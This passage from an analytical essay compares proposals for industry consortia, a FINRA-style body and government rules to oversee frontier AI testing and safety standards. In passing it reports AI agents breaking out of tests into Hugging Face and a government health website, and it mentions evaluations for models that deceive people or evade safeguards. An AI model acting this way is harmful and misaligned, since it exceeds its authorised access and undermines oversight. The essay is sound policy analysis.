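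Their consortium would therefore assign the work itself. A developer would apply before training a model, and the consortium would classify the model mainly by the computing power needed to train it. Evaluators would test the largest models, called "frontier" systems, continuously during training and try to provoke dangerous behaviour, since nobody could know beforehand what new abilities might appear. Smaller advanced models, which the proposal calls "fringe" systems, would face equally strict tests, but ones that evaluators had already proven on earlier models.

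The consortium would divide the evaluation of each frontier model among several organisations according to their strengths. One might test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and another whether it could attack computer networks. Each organisation would recommend approving or rejecting the model. If an evaluator found a new danger, the consortium would warn other developers, coordinate a response such as a pause in training, and update its standards.

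Suppose three evaluators have an 80%, 60% and 30% chance of noticing a particular danger. A developer that wants a clean report hires the weakest, which leaves a 70% chance that nobody notices the danger. If the consortium assigns the other two instead, that chance falls to 8%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Evaluators that use the same methods would tend to miss the same dangers, so the consortium would need several evaluators with different methods.

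Evaluators would need separate accreditation for each type of risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested issuing a limited number of certificates, so that evaluators would compete for them by developing better methods. The consortium might also set the prices of evaluations so that somebody worked on the less tractable risks. They acknowledged that price-setting could break competition law. A shortage of certificates could also delay safe models.

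Developers and evaluators would both be eligible to join, but members with a conflict of interest might take no part in decisions. The proposal left open whether developers would pay fees, governments would subsidise the work, or both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues pointed to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where richer countries pay more but each country has one vote. Some of the largest contributors had tried to gain more influence at CERN, mostly without success.

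#### How it might fail

Gruetzemacher and colleagues described several ways their proposal might fail. Developers or evaluators might gain too much power in the consortium and turn it into a lobby. Its standards might go unenforced, either because it had failed to win the support of regulators and countries outside the West, or because its experts had fallen behind the industry. Some companies might join only to learn from the others. The consortium might also depend so heavily on one member that it collapsed when that member left, or it might survive as a "zombie" that made no further progress.

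Weak enforcement seems the most likely of these failures, because the consortium could not block a model unless governments required its approval. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the consortium to Quality Assurance International, which certifies organic food and can withhold its label from a farm. They noted that the comparison is limited, because a country can keep mislabelled food out of its shops whatever its neighbours do, but a dangerous AI model in one country can harm people in another.

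### Hassabis's plan

In 2023 Gruetzemacher and colleagues criticised a Google DeepMind paper for suggesting that developers' own teams should do most tests of a model's capabilities. On 14 July 2026 the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a plan for a large outside body to do such tests (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board, and industry would probably provide most of the money. At first, developers would voluntarily share their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The body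 would test the models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

Developers would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to create its own secret tests later, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

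Hassabis would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied mainly on computing power. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, so they would identify a small but very capable one. But nobody can run them until a model is at least partly trained, whereas a developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use before training starts.

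Another weakness is that the review comes in the last month before release, too late to prevent accidents during development. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, while developers are still building their models. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the software-sharing site Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests.

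#### Support and objections

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called it thoughtful. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* suggests that one reason for their support was the shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 a month earlier, which had shown that Washington could have a powerful model switched off overnight. Companies may have preferred a predictable review to another sudden order.

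According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a stronger body, a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block a model from its first day. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory. Kahn adds that even a compulsory American test would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

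TechCentral points out that Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A condition on sales in the United States would give the body some influence over companies that want American customers, but much less over a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House was already considering a similar idea in July. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI standards body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled, which Stan attributes to a lack of support within the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, also mentions public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of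 the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

The result was the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would operate without federal oversight. OpenAI has confirmed that a standards body is in preparation, but the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information and may have changed since September.

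According to 李's summary of that report, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting accidents and security breaches. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit independent auditors. The accreditation resembles what Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed, except that the developers would control the body that accredits their auditors.

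#### What the founders had not settled

In September the working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already had a testing centre, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. Kahn reported in July that the centre's director had resigned after about three months, and that the centre was believed to have lost influence in disputes within the administration.

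Membership was also undecided. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, although the authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The founders would therefore set the capability threshold that determines which of their competitors face extra costs. Leaving open models out would also be risky, since a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A board with a majority from outside the three companies could set the threshold more credibly.

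The group had considered several prominent people for its leading positions, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as leader and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as scientific adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took the role while still running METR, she would be advising a body that accredits METR and its competitors.

Stan noted that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about a risk by creating new institutions that don't solve the problem. The Forum's record gives some support to this criticism.

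On 22 November, two months after The Information's report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still calling for industry-wide standards, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). He wanted developers to agree on capability limits and not to cross them until researchers could better understand and monitor their models.

Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. One advantage is that developers can measure it during training. They would have to use the same text and method for the figures to be comparable. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Such an agreement would require much more of companies than a common test and carry a much higher antitrust risk.

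| | Review board (2022) | Huang and Siddarth's consortium (2023) | Evaluation consortium (2023) | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Advise on researchers' requests to study models | Monitor effects, audit, write standards and build tools | Accredit evaluators, assign tests and coordinate responses | Set standards for testing and incident reports, and accredit auditors |
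| Members | People from universities, companies and civil society | Companies that build or use models, with outsiders helping to set standards | Developers and evaluators, perhaps with unequal rights | Three founding companies, with other members undecided |
| Funding | Not specified | Dues, or public money if dues fall short | Fees, public money or both | Not announced |
| Access to models | Whatever the developer allows | By agreement | Before and during training | Undecided |
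| Power to compel | None, since the developer decides | None | Only if governments require its approval | Not announced |

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit. It writes and enforces rules for brokerages, licenses their staff, monitors markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its members fund it through fees, as in an ordinary industry body, but its power comes from federal law.

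In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. Since 1983 the law has required almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join one. In 2007 the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which now oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, and fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. In 2021 it fined the trading company Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, and ordered the company to pay customers about $12.6 million. Expulsion is a more serious threat, because an expelled brokerage generally can't do business with the public.

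The SEC supervises FINRA closely. It must approve most of FINRA's new rules before they take effect, and it inspects FINRA's work. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The Constitution may also require this supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body may not exercise so much government power without supervision. If Congress let an AI body ban models, it would probably also have to let a public agency review the bans, and the agency would need to work quickly in an emergency.

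#### FINRA's record

FINRA's powers have not eliminated misconduct. In 2019 the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru published a study of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year.

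The study shows that many repeat offenders can stay in business even when membership is compulsory and disciplinary records are public. It doesn't show how much worse advisers would have behaved without FINRA. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, a practice the Standards Authority for Frontier AI might usefully imitate.

Kahn cites more direct criticism of FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over investors. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients gain from finding fault with brokerages, but labelling none is hard to defend if even a few of the 13 were as risky as SLCG claimed.

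Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has complained that large firms may find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. If compliance costs a firm $10 million a year and FINRA catches a negligent firm once every four years, a $20 million fine costs the negligent firm an average of $5 million a year, half the cost of compliance. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to make compliance cheaper. Fines for a leading AI developer would probably need to be much larger, since early release of a successful model can be worth a great deal.

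#### What a voluntary body would lack

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every brokerage that deals with the public | Voluntary |
| Access to information | Can demand documents and testimony | Depends on what members agree to |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, and expulsion that generally ends a firm's business with the public | Not announced |
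| Public oversight | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None |

The companies could reproduce some of these features by contract. Each could promise to stay for several years and deposit a large sum, which it would lose if independent arbitrators found that it had broken the rules. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a company that expected to break the rules would have the most reason not to sign. Expulsion from a private body would also not stop a developer from selling its models.

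The companies can't easily make their own oversight independent either. At FINRA, governors who represent the public must outnumber those from industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that even such a board can shift towards industry if its public members acquire conflicts of interest. They also compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

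Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have funders outside the industry pay for the standards and developers pay for shared testing equipment. Non-profit organisations committed to the public interest would carry out the evaluations. This seems feasible, because writing a standard costs far less than testing models at scale, so the body would need only a modest amount of outside money.

They would also have each developer promise several years of funding together with access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This would address the weakness of reviewing models just before release. But it would make the body a target for spies, because it could examine every leading developer's unreleased models. FINRA has never held anything comparable, so its rules offer little guidance on how to protect such access.

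### What governments have done

Governments could give a consortium the authority it lacks, but their recent measures do this only in part. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Reuters reports that in December the companies set deadlines for carrying it out. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 for internal controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January.

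The accord would support a consortium, because the auditors will need common standards. It also covers Meta, which the Standards Authority for Frontier AI may leave out at first. But if the authority starts work in 2027, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it can accredit any. It would then have to either reject some auditors that its own founders had hired or accept them all and start with a low standard.

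Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said on 12 October that it wanted to help industry develop good practice that might later become formal standards, but was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It could therefore strengthen a consortium's technical work and would give the founders an outside check on tests that were too easy, though it would not stop a developer from ignoring the results.

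The Paris call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies launched in November 2026, is also voluntary. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies as supporters. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems, shut down systems that go wrong, and develop and follow common technical standards. It is unclear how anyone will enforce these promises.

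The call needs a body to write its standards, so it could give a consortium more international support, but could also lead to a competing set of standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google and the United States did not. Cohere also signed, although its chief executive had accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel. The company may therefore object less to common standards than to its largest competitors writing them.

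In its original form, California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could use a model's certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The attorney general could withdraw an organisation's approval if, for example, it lost its independence from the industry.

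This protection from lawsuits would give a consortium a strong selective incentive to offer its members. But the state could approve several organisations, and developers would then have a reason to choose the most lenient, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared. The defence could also leave injured people without compensation if a certifier had missed a danger. A bill of this kind would work better if the certifier, rather than the developer, assigned the evaluators, and if the state regularly compared certifiers' decisions.

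Under Amodei's proposal, a federal agency rather than a consortium would make the final decision on whether a developer may release a model. The agency could still adopt a consortium's tests, just as American states enforce a boiler code that engineers wrote. It would keep the power to change or reject those tests.

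## How far the historical record carries over

None of the proposed bodies has governed a foundation model yet, so the case for them depends on what consortia have done elsewhere. Huang and Siddarth argued by analogy that a consortium would probably help with foundation models, because they raise commons problems and consortia have helped with such problems in other fields.

The historical record carries over to foundation models only if the past cases are typical and not just the best ones. The features that foundation models share with those cases must also have contributed to their success. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that a similarity supports an analogy only if it is causally connected to the outcome. Boilers and foundation models both have customers in almost every industry, for example, but that isn't why boilers became safer. Foundation models also must not differ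 from the earlier cases in a way that would cancel the effect of the shared features.

### The consortia that people forget

Suppose companies set up 100 consortia and 30 succeed. People remember most of the successes, because their standards are still in use, but few of the failures.

| | All consortia | Remembered consortia |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 30 | 25 |
| Failed | 70 | 5 |
| Success rate | 30% | 83% |

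Anyone who judges by the cases people remember will greatly overestimate the success rate. Collecting more examples doesn't help if people choose them the same way.

Selective memory can also make an irrelevant feature seem to cause success. Suppose 80 of the 100 consortia started early in the life of their industry and 24 of them succeeded, while 6 of the 20 that started late succeeded. Both groups succeeded 30% of the time, so starting early made no difference. But about 20 of the 25 remembered successes would have started early, and someone who read only their histories might conclude that starting early helps. Huang and Siddarth drew that conclusion from a single success, the W3C.

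Nobody has a full count of consortia, but partial counts suggest that many don't survive. *Linux Foundation is Eating the World*, from jolts.world, estimates that private companies have led "many hundreds – perhaps thousands" of technology consortia. *Exploring standards consortium survival in high tech industries* (2017) notes that researchers had largely neglected the question of which ones survive.

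*Attributes and Dynamic Development Phases of Informal ICT Standards Consortia* (Pohlmann, 2010) followed 435 consortia in information and communication technology (ICT) from 1998 to 2009. After the dot-com bubble burst, 107 disappeared between May 2001 and October 2002. Another 50 ended or merged in 2006–07, soon after the total had peaked at 304. Not all of these were failures, since some of the earlier group had also merged and a consortium may close because it has finished its work. Pohlmann saw the rapid turnover as a sign of flexibility. That view is reasonable for consortia that set file formats, but a body that oversees a dangerous technology has to keep operating when its members have a bad year.

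Pattberg and Widerberg (2015) report weaker results in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, which reviews evidence on about 340 partnerships between governments, companies and charities that registered with the United Nations after a 2002 summit. More than five years after the partnerships began, about 38% had produced little or nothing measurable. Another 86, about a quarter, were doing work with no direct relation to their stated goals. That leaves little more than a third doing what they had promised, and even those had not necessarily solved the problems they were set up to address.

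However, only 30% of the partnerships seemed to have staff, and 15% had a budget plan. Many had no means of paying for their work, so they were not consortia in the full sense. A body funded by three rich companies should do better than this average. Some well-organised partnerships did very well, including the GAVI Alliance, which helps to spread vaccination. State backing doesn't guarantee survival. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 no longer existed by 2015.

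The Secure Digital Music Initiative asked companies for restraint and failed. About 200 record labels, electronics manufacturers and other companies joined it from late 1998 to stop music piracy. They planned to put inaudible watermarks in new recordings, and manufacturers would build players that could not play illegal copies. This would protect the labels' revenue but make each manufacturer's players less attractive.

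In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative invited the public to try to remove its watermarks. Researchers led by Edward Felten of Princeton University soon reported that they had defeated all four. In May 2001 the group announced that its members could not agree on a technology, and it never resumed its work. That October Apple launched the iPod, which played unprotected MP3 files. The initiative had money, experts, a large membership and an early start, but manufacturers had little reason to comply and it had no way to make them.

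### Matching problems by incentives

Consortia attempt such different things that an average success rate would be of limited use, even if somebody could calculate it. One of Pattberg and Widerberg's nine conditions for success is a good fit with the problem's structure, so it makes more sense to compare each shared problem of foundation models with the historical case in which the parties had the most similar incentives.

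| Shared problem | Nearest case | Similar incentives | What the case predicts for a voluntary consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common formats | HTML | Every company gains from compatibility | Rivals converge, and the makers of the most popular products decide the details |
| Strain on public web sources | Do Not Track | Obeying the signal costs money and ignoring it costs almost nothing | Many crawlers take what they want until a law or a technical barrier stops them |
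| Safety research without commercial value | The fund for OpenSSL | Everyone benefits, whoever pays | Money arrives after a disaster but falls short before one |
| Incident information | INPO | A few companies face similar dangers and suffer from one another's accidents | Members learn a lot and the public learns little |
| Industry reputation | Responsible Care | Outsiders judge all the companies together | Careless companies join but don't improve |
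| Tests of rivals' models | Peer review of audit firms | A company that gives a harsh review may receive one | Reviews are informative among many firms but lenient among the largest few |
| Restraint in release | DNA screening | Members pay, the public benefits, and one careless supplier can cause the harm | Most large companies take part, and the others undo much of the protection |

The quick adoption of the Model Context Protocol and the poor compliance with robots.txt fit the first two rows.

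Some predictions may be too optimistic. INPO could rely on a regulator and an insurer, but an AI consortium that shares incident reports has neither. The comparison with DNA screening is also generous. A DNA manufacturer that refuses a suspicious order loses one sale, whereas a developer that withholds its best model might lose its place among the leaders. But a model that behaves badly could damage its developer's own systems first, or among the first, so the developer has a selfish reason for caution that a DNA manufacturer largely lacks.

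A consortium can sometimes improve companies' incentives by combining a burden with something they want. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards that reduce harm from those that reconcile the laws of different countries, and note that many international standards try to do both. The national boiler code did both, and a strict AI test might too if passing it once let a company sell in several markets.

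The internet offers a more hopeful precedent for new bodies. ISO tried to write internet standards but had little success, because newer organisations such as the IETF had more support. Roberts and Ziosi see some merit in expecting an agile AI consortium to overtake the official bodies in the same way. But they think this inference goes too far, because internet protocols solved a compatibility problem and AI safety standards mostly don't.

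### Speed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. If a committee started work on the day a leading model first showed a dangerous ability, open models could have that ability for 14 to 32 months before the standard appeared.

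A consortium doesn't have to work like ISO, though. Its main standard could specify who tests a model and when, while specialists revise the tests every few weeks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest learning from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, whose members deal with computer attacks and have to adopt new standards quickly.

A small consortium may also be faster. Basile (2025), in *Success in ICT Standards Development*, collected data on 92 ICT consortia and dropped 12 with suspiciously high output figures. Among the rest, larger and more diverse consortia produced fewer technical documents, but neither size nor diversity was significantly related to how long a consortium lasted.

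This evidence is weak because it comes from a master's thesis, and the number of documents is a poor measure of their quality. Basile also replaced any newly selected consortium whose information was unavailable, which probably favoured consortia that had survived. But Roberts and Ziosi heard something similar in their interviews. New participants who could not attend regularly sometimes reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled, and one interviewee thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

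The broad membership that Huang and Siddarth wanted as a protection against capture therefore slows a consortium down. Paying outsiders to attend regularly would reduce the delay, since much of it comes from irregular attendance.

### Developers outside the consortium

A four-month lag also limits what the leading developers can achieve by withholding models. Suppose they withhold one that is unusually good at finding security flaws. After about four months, an open model may offer the same ability, and continuing to withhold theirs would then cost them sales without protecting many people. The four months are still valuable if software companies use them to repair the flaws. The lag in any one skill may be longer or shorter than Epoch's overall estimate.

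Only a few companies can build frontier models, and small groups usually find it easier to cooperate. But these companies compete fiercely. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, says there is "no consensus among them" about standards (Scripps News, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against having a standards body at all.

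The supply of computing power is concentrated too. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Nvidia's chips power the vast majority of AI systems. Such a supplier could refuse to sell to developers that break safety rules, much as browser makers reject careless certificate authorities. Nvidia seems unlikely to do this voluntarily, because it profits from selling more chips and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the developers' warnings "irresponsible" in September. A government could force suppliers to act, for example through export controls. But controlling chips mainly affects the training of new models. It has much less effect on models that people have already downloaded, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

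### National rivalry and secrecy

Most of the successful consortia worked within one country or among allies. Foreign competition helped some of them form. SEMATECH's founders, for example, cooperated because Japanese chip makers were gaining on them. The same motive can work against AI safety, because American developers who fear Chinese competition have a reason to cooperate on moving faster but not on slowing down.

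Rival countries have nevertheless accepted common rules when ignoring them carried a penalty. In 1989 the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and China joined in 2007. Brookings points out that a country that breaks these rules risks being blacklisted in the financial markets. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the International Civil Aviation Organization, which employs its own auditors to inspect its members' aviation systems.

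Both are organisations of states, so they support the case for a treaty more than for a consortium of companies. The penalty would also be weaker in AI, because banks need foreign partners and airlines need somewhere to land, but a developer can do well in a large home market or publish its model for anyone to download. The French presidency announced no sanctions with the Paris call of November 2026. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

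Even between companies in the same country, cooperation lasts only if each member can see whether the others are keeping their promises. A utility can't hide a blackout, and anyone can examine a website's certificate. But a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally for months without its competitors knowing.

Inspectors can solve part of this problem because they can see what competitors can't. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in rival countries, and INPO's teams examine reactors without publishing the grades they give. The evaluators who now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic could do something similar for AI. But the developers have granted this access voluntarily until now, so a consortium would need to make it a lasting condition of membership.

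### Learning from accidents

American engineers had well over a hundred boiler explosions a year to learn from. Sam Altman of OpenAI hopes AI companies can learn in a similar way. According to CNA, he argues that accidents are unavoidable with any new technology, and that learning quickly from small ones may prevent catastrophic ones.

Learning from small accidents will help prevent large ones only if both have the same causes. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems probably gives useful warning of worse escapes, but a model might help a terrorist create a new disease without any smaller accident happening first.

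Rare disasters also make it hard to know whether a consortium is working. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one, even if the consortium does nothing. Outsiders would have to judge it by other evidence, such as near misses and the results of surprise inspections.

An industry doesn't always need a catastrophe before it acts. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months. The AI incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, could have a similar effect, though they apparently didn't inspire the planned standards body. Scripps News reports that Hassabis's July essay prompted those talks. The incidents may have made the companies more willing to pay for such a body, and they have certainly made some governments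 more willing to legislate.

### Regulation, liability and public provision

The main alternatives deserve the same scrutiny as consortia. People remember successful laws better than useless ones too, so comparing the average consortium with the best regulator would be unfair.

On 10 November 2026 Australia announced plans for binding rules on frontier AI companies. The same day it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

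Such a law would bind companies that would never join a consortium, provided they operate in Australia. It would have less effect on a foreign developer that only publishes a model online. The government has not yet produced a draft law or said which models it would cover. Piper Alderman also notes that the announcement didn't address limits on how officials may use what companies disclose in incident reports. Without such limits, companies may report as little as they can, although the review recommended exploring protections for those that report.

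Under liability, a court instead makes a company pay for the harm it causes. This gives the company a reason to be careful without requiring anyone to write detailed rules in advance. It works best when victims can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay.

A developer with assets of $100 billion might consider releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than $100 billion, so its own expected cost is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although the precaution would save five times its cost. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap and give insurers a reason to inspect developers, as they already inspect boilers and reactors. But no insurer is likely to cover an entire trillion-dollar loss.

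Under public provision, the state pays for the shared good. Taxes overcome free riding more reliably than voluntary fees. Governments could fund web archives and safety research as they funded the Human Genome Project. But public money doesn't restrain a careless developer, and a later government can withdraw it.

| | Consortium | Direct regulation | Liability | Public provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
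| Whom it binds | Members | Companies under the state's authority | Companies that a court can reach | No developer, though taxpayers must pay |
| When it acts | Before harm, if members agree | Before harm, once the law is in force | Payment comes after harm, but the prospect encourages care | Before harm |
| Usual source of expertise | Members' own staff | Officials, often with help from industry | Expert witnesses | Public or publicly funded researchers |
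| Main weakness | Free riding and lenient rules | Slow or poorly enforced rules | Harm that is too large or hard to trace | Unreliable budgets and no power to restrain |
| Most suitable AI problem | Common formats, and warnings among a few developers | Restraint in release | Moderate harm to identifiable people | Web archives and safety research |

Consortia do well in this comparison when companies already want to cooperate. Law is clearly better at restraining the release of models because it can bind companies that would rather not take part.

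### Does a consortium delay law or prepare for it?

Since restraint probably needs a law, a consortium's effect on legislation may matter more than anything it achieves by itself. Suppose a consortium costs 1 to set up and has a 30% chance of producing a benefit worth 10. Its expected benefit is 3, so on its own it is worth trying. But if it persuades legislators to drop a law that had a 50% chance of producing the same benefit, society loses an expected benefit of 5. If it instead raises the law's chance of success from 50% to 70%, the additional expected benefit of 2 justifies the cost even if the consortium achieves nothing else.

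American auditing best supports the view that self-regulation delays law. In 1978, a year after the accountants' institute created its peer-review programme, Representative John Moss introduced a bill to set up a federally supervised body to oversee firms that audited public companies. The bill failed, and Congress did not create a public inspector until 2002, after Enron collapsed. The peer-review programme gave legislators a respectable reason to wait, though nobody can prove that the bill would have passed without it.

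AI companies could give legislators a similar reason. Brookings warns that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problems while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Johnson told CNN that Congress was less qualified than the developers and that AI leaders should meet to work out standards with the government. By contrast, CNA quotes Senator Bernie Sanders calling for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

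The power grid is the best case for the view that a consortium prepares the way for law. When Congress authorized binding reliability standards, NERC already had staff, committees and draft standards, and in 2007 federal regulators approved 83 of the 107 standards it had submitted. A new agency would have taken years to produce as much. But the voluntary system had lasted almost 40 years and ended only after the 2003 blackout, so the grid is also some evidence that a consortium can delay law.

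Many utilities asked Congress to make their rules enforceable, whereas the accountants offered peer review as a substitute for federal control. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have moved from the utilities' approach towards the accountants'. Stan reports that they first wanted federal oversight and then planned an authority of their own, though the White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves. They could return to the utilities' approach by drafting standards that a regulator can adopt, publishing how well each member follows them, and supporting a law that would make the standards compulsory.
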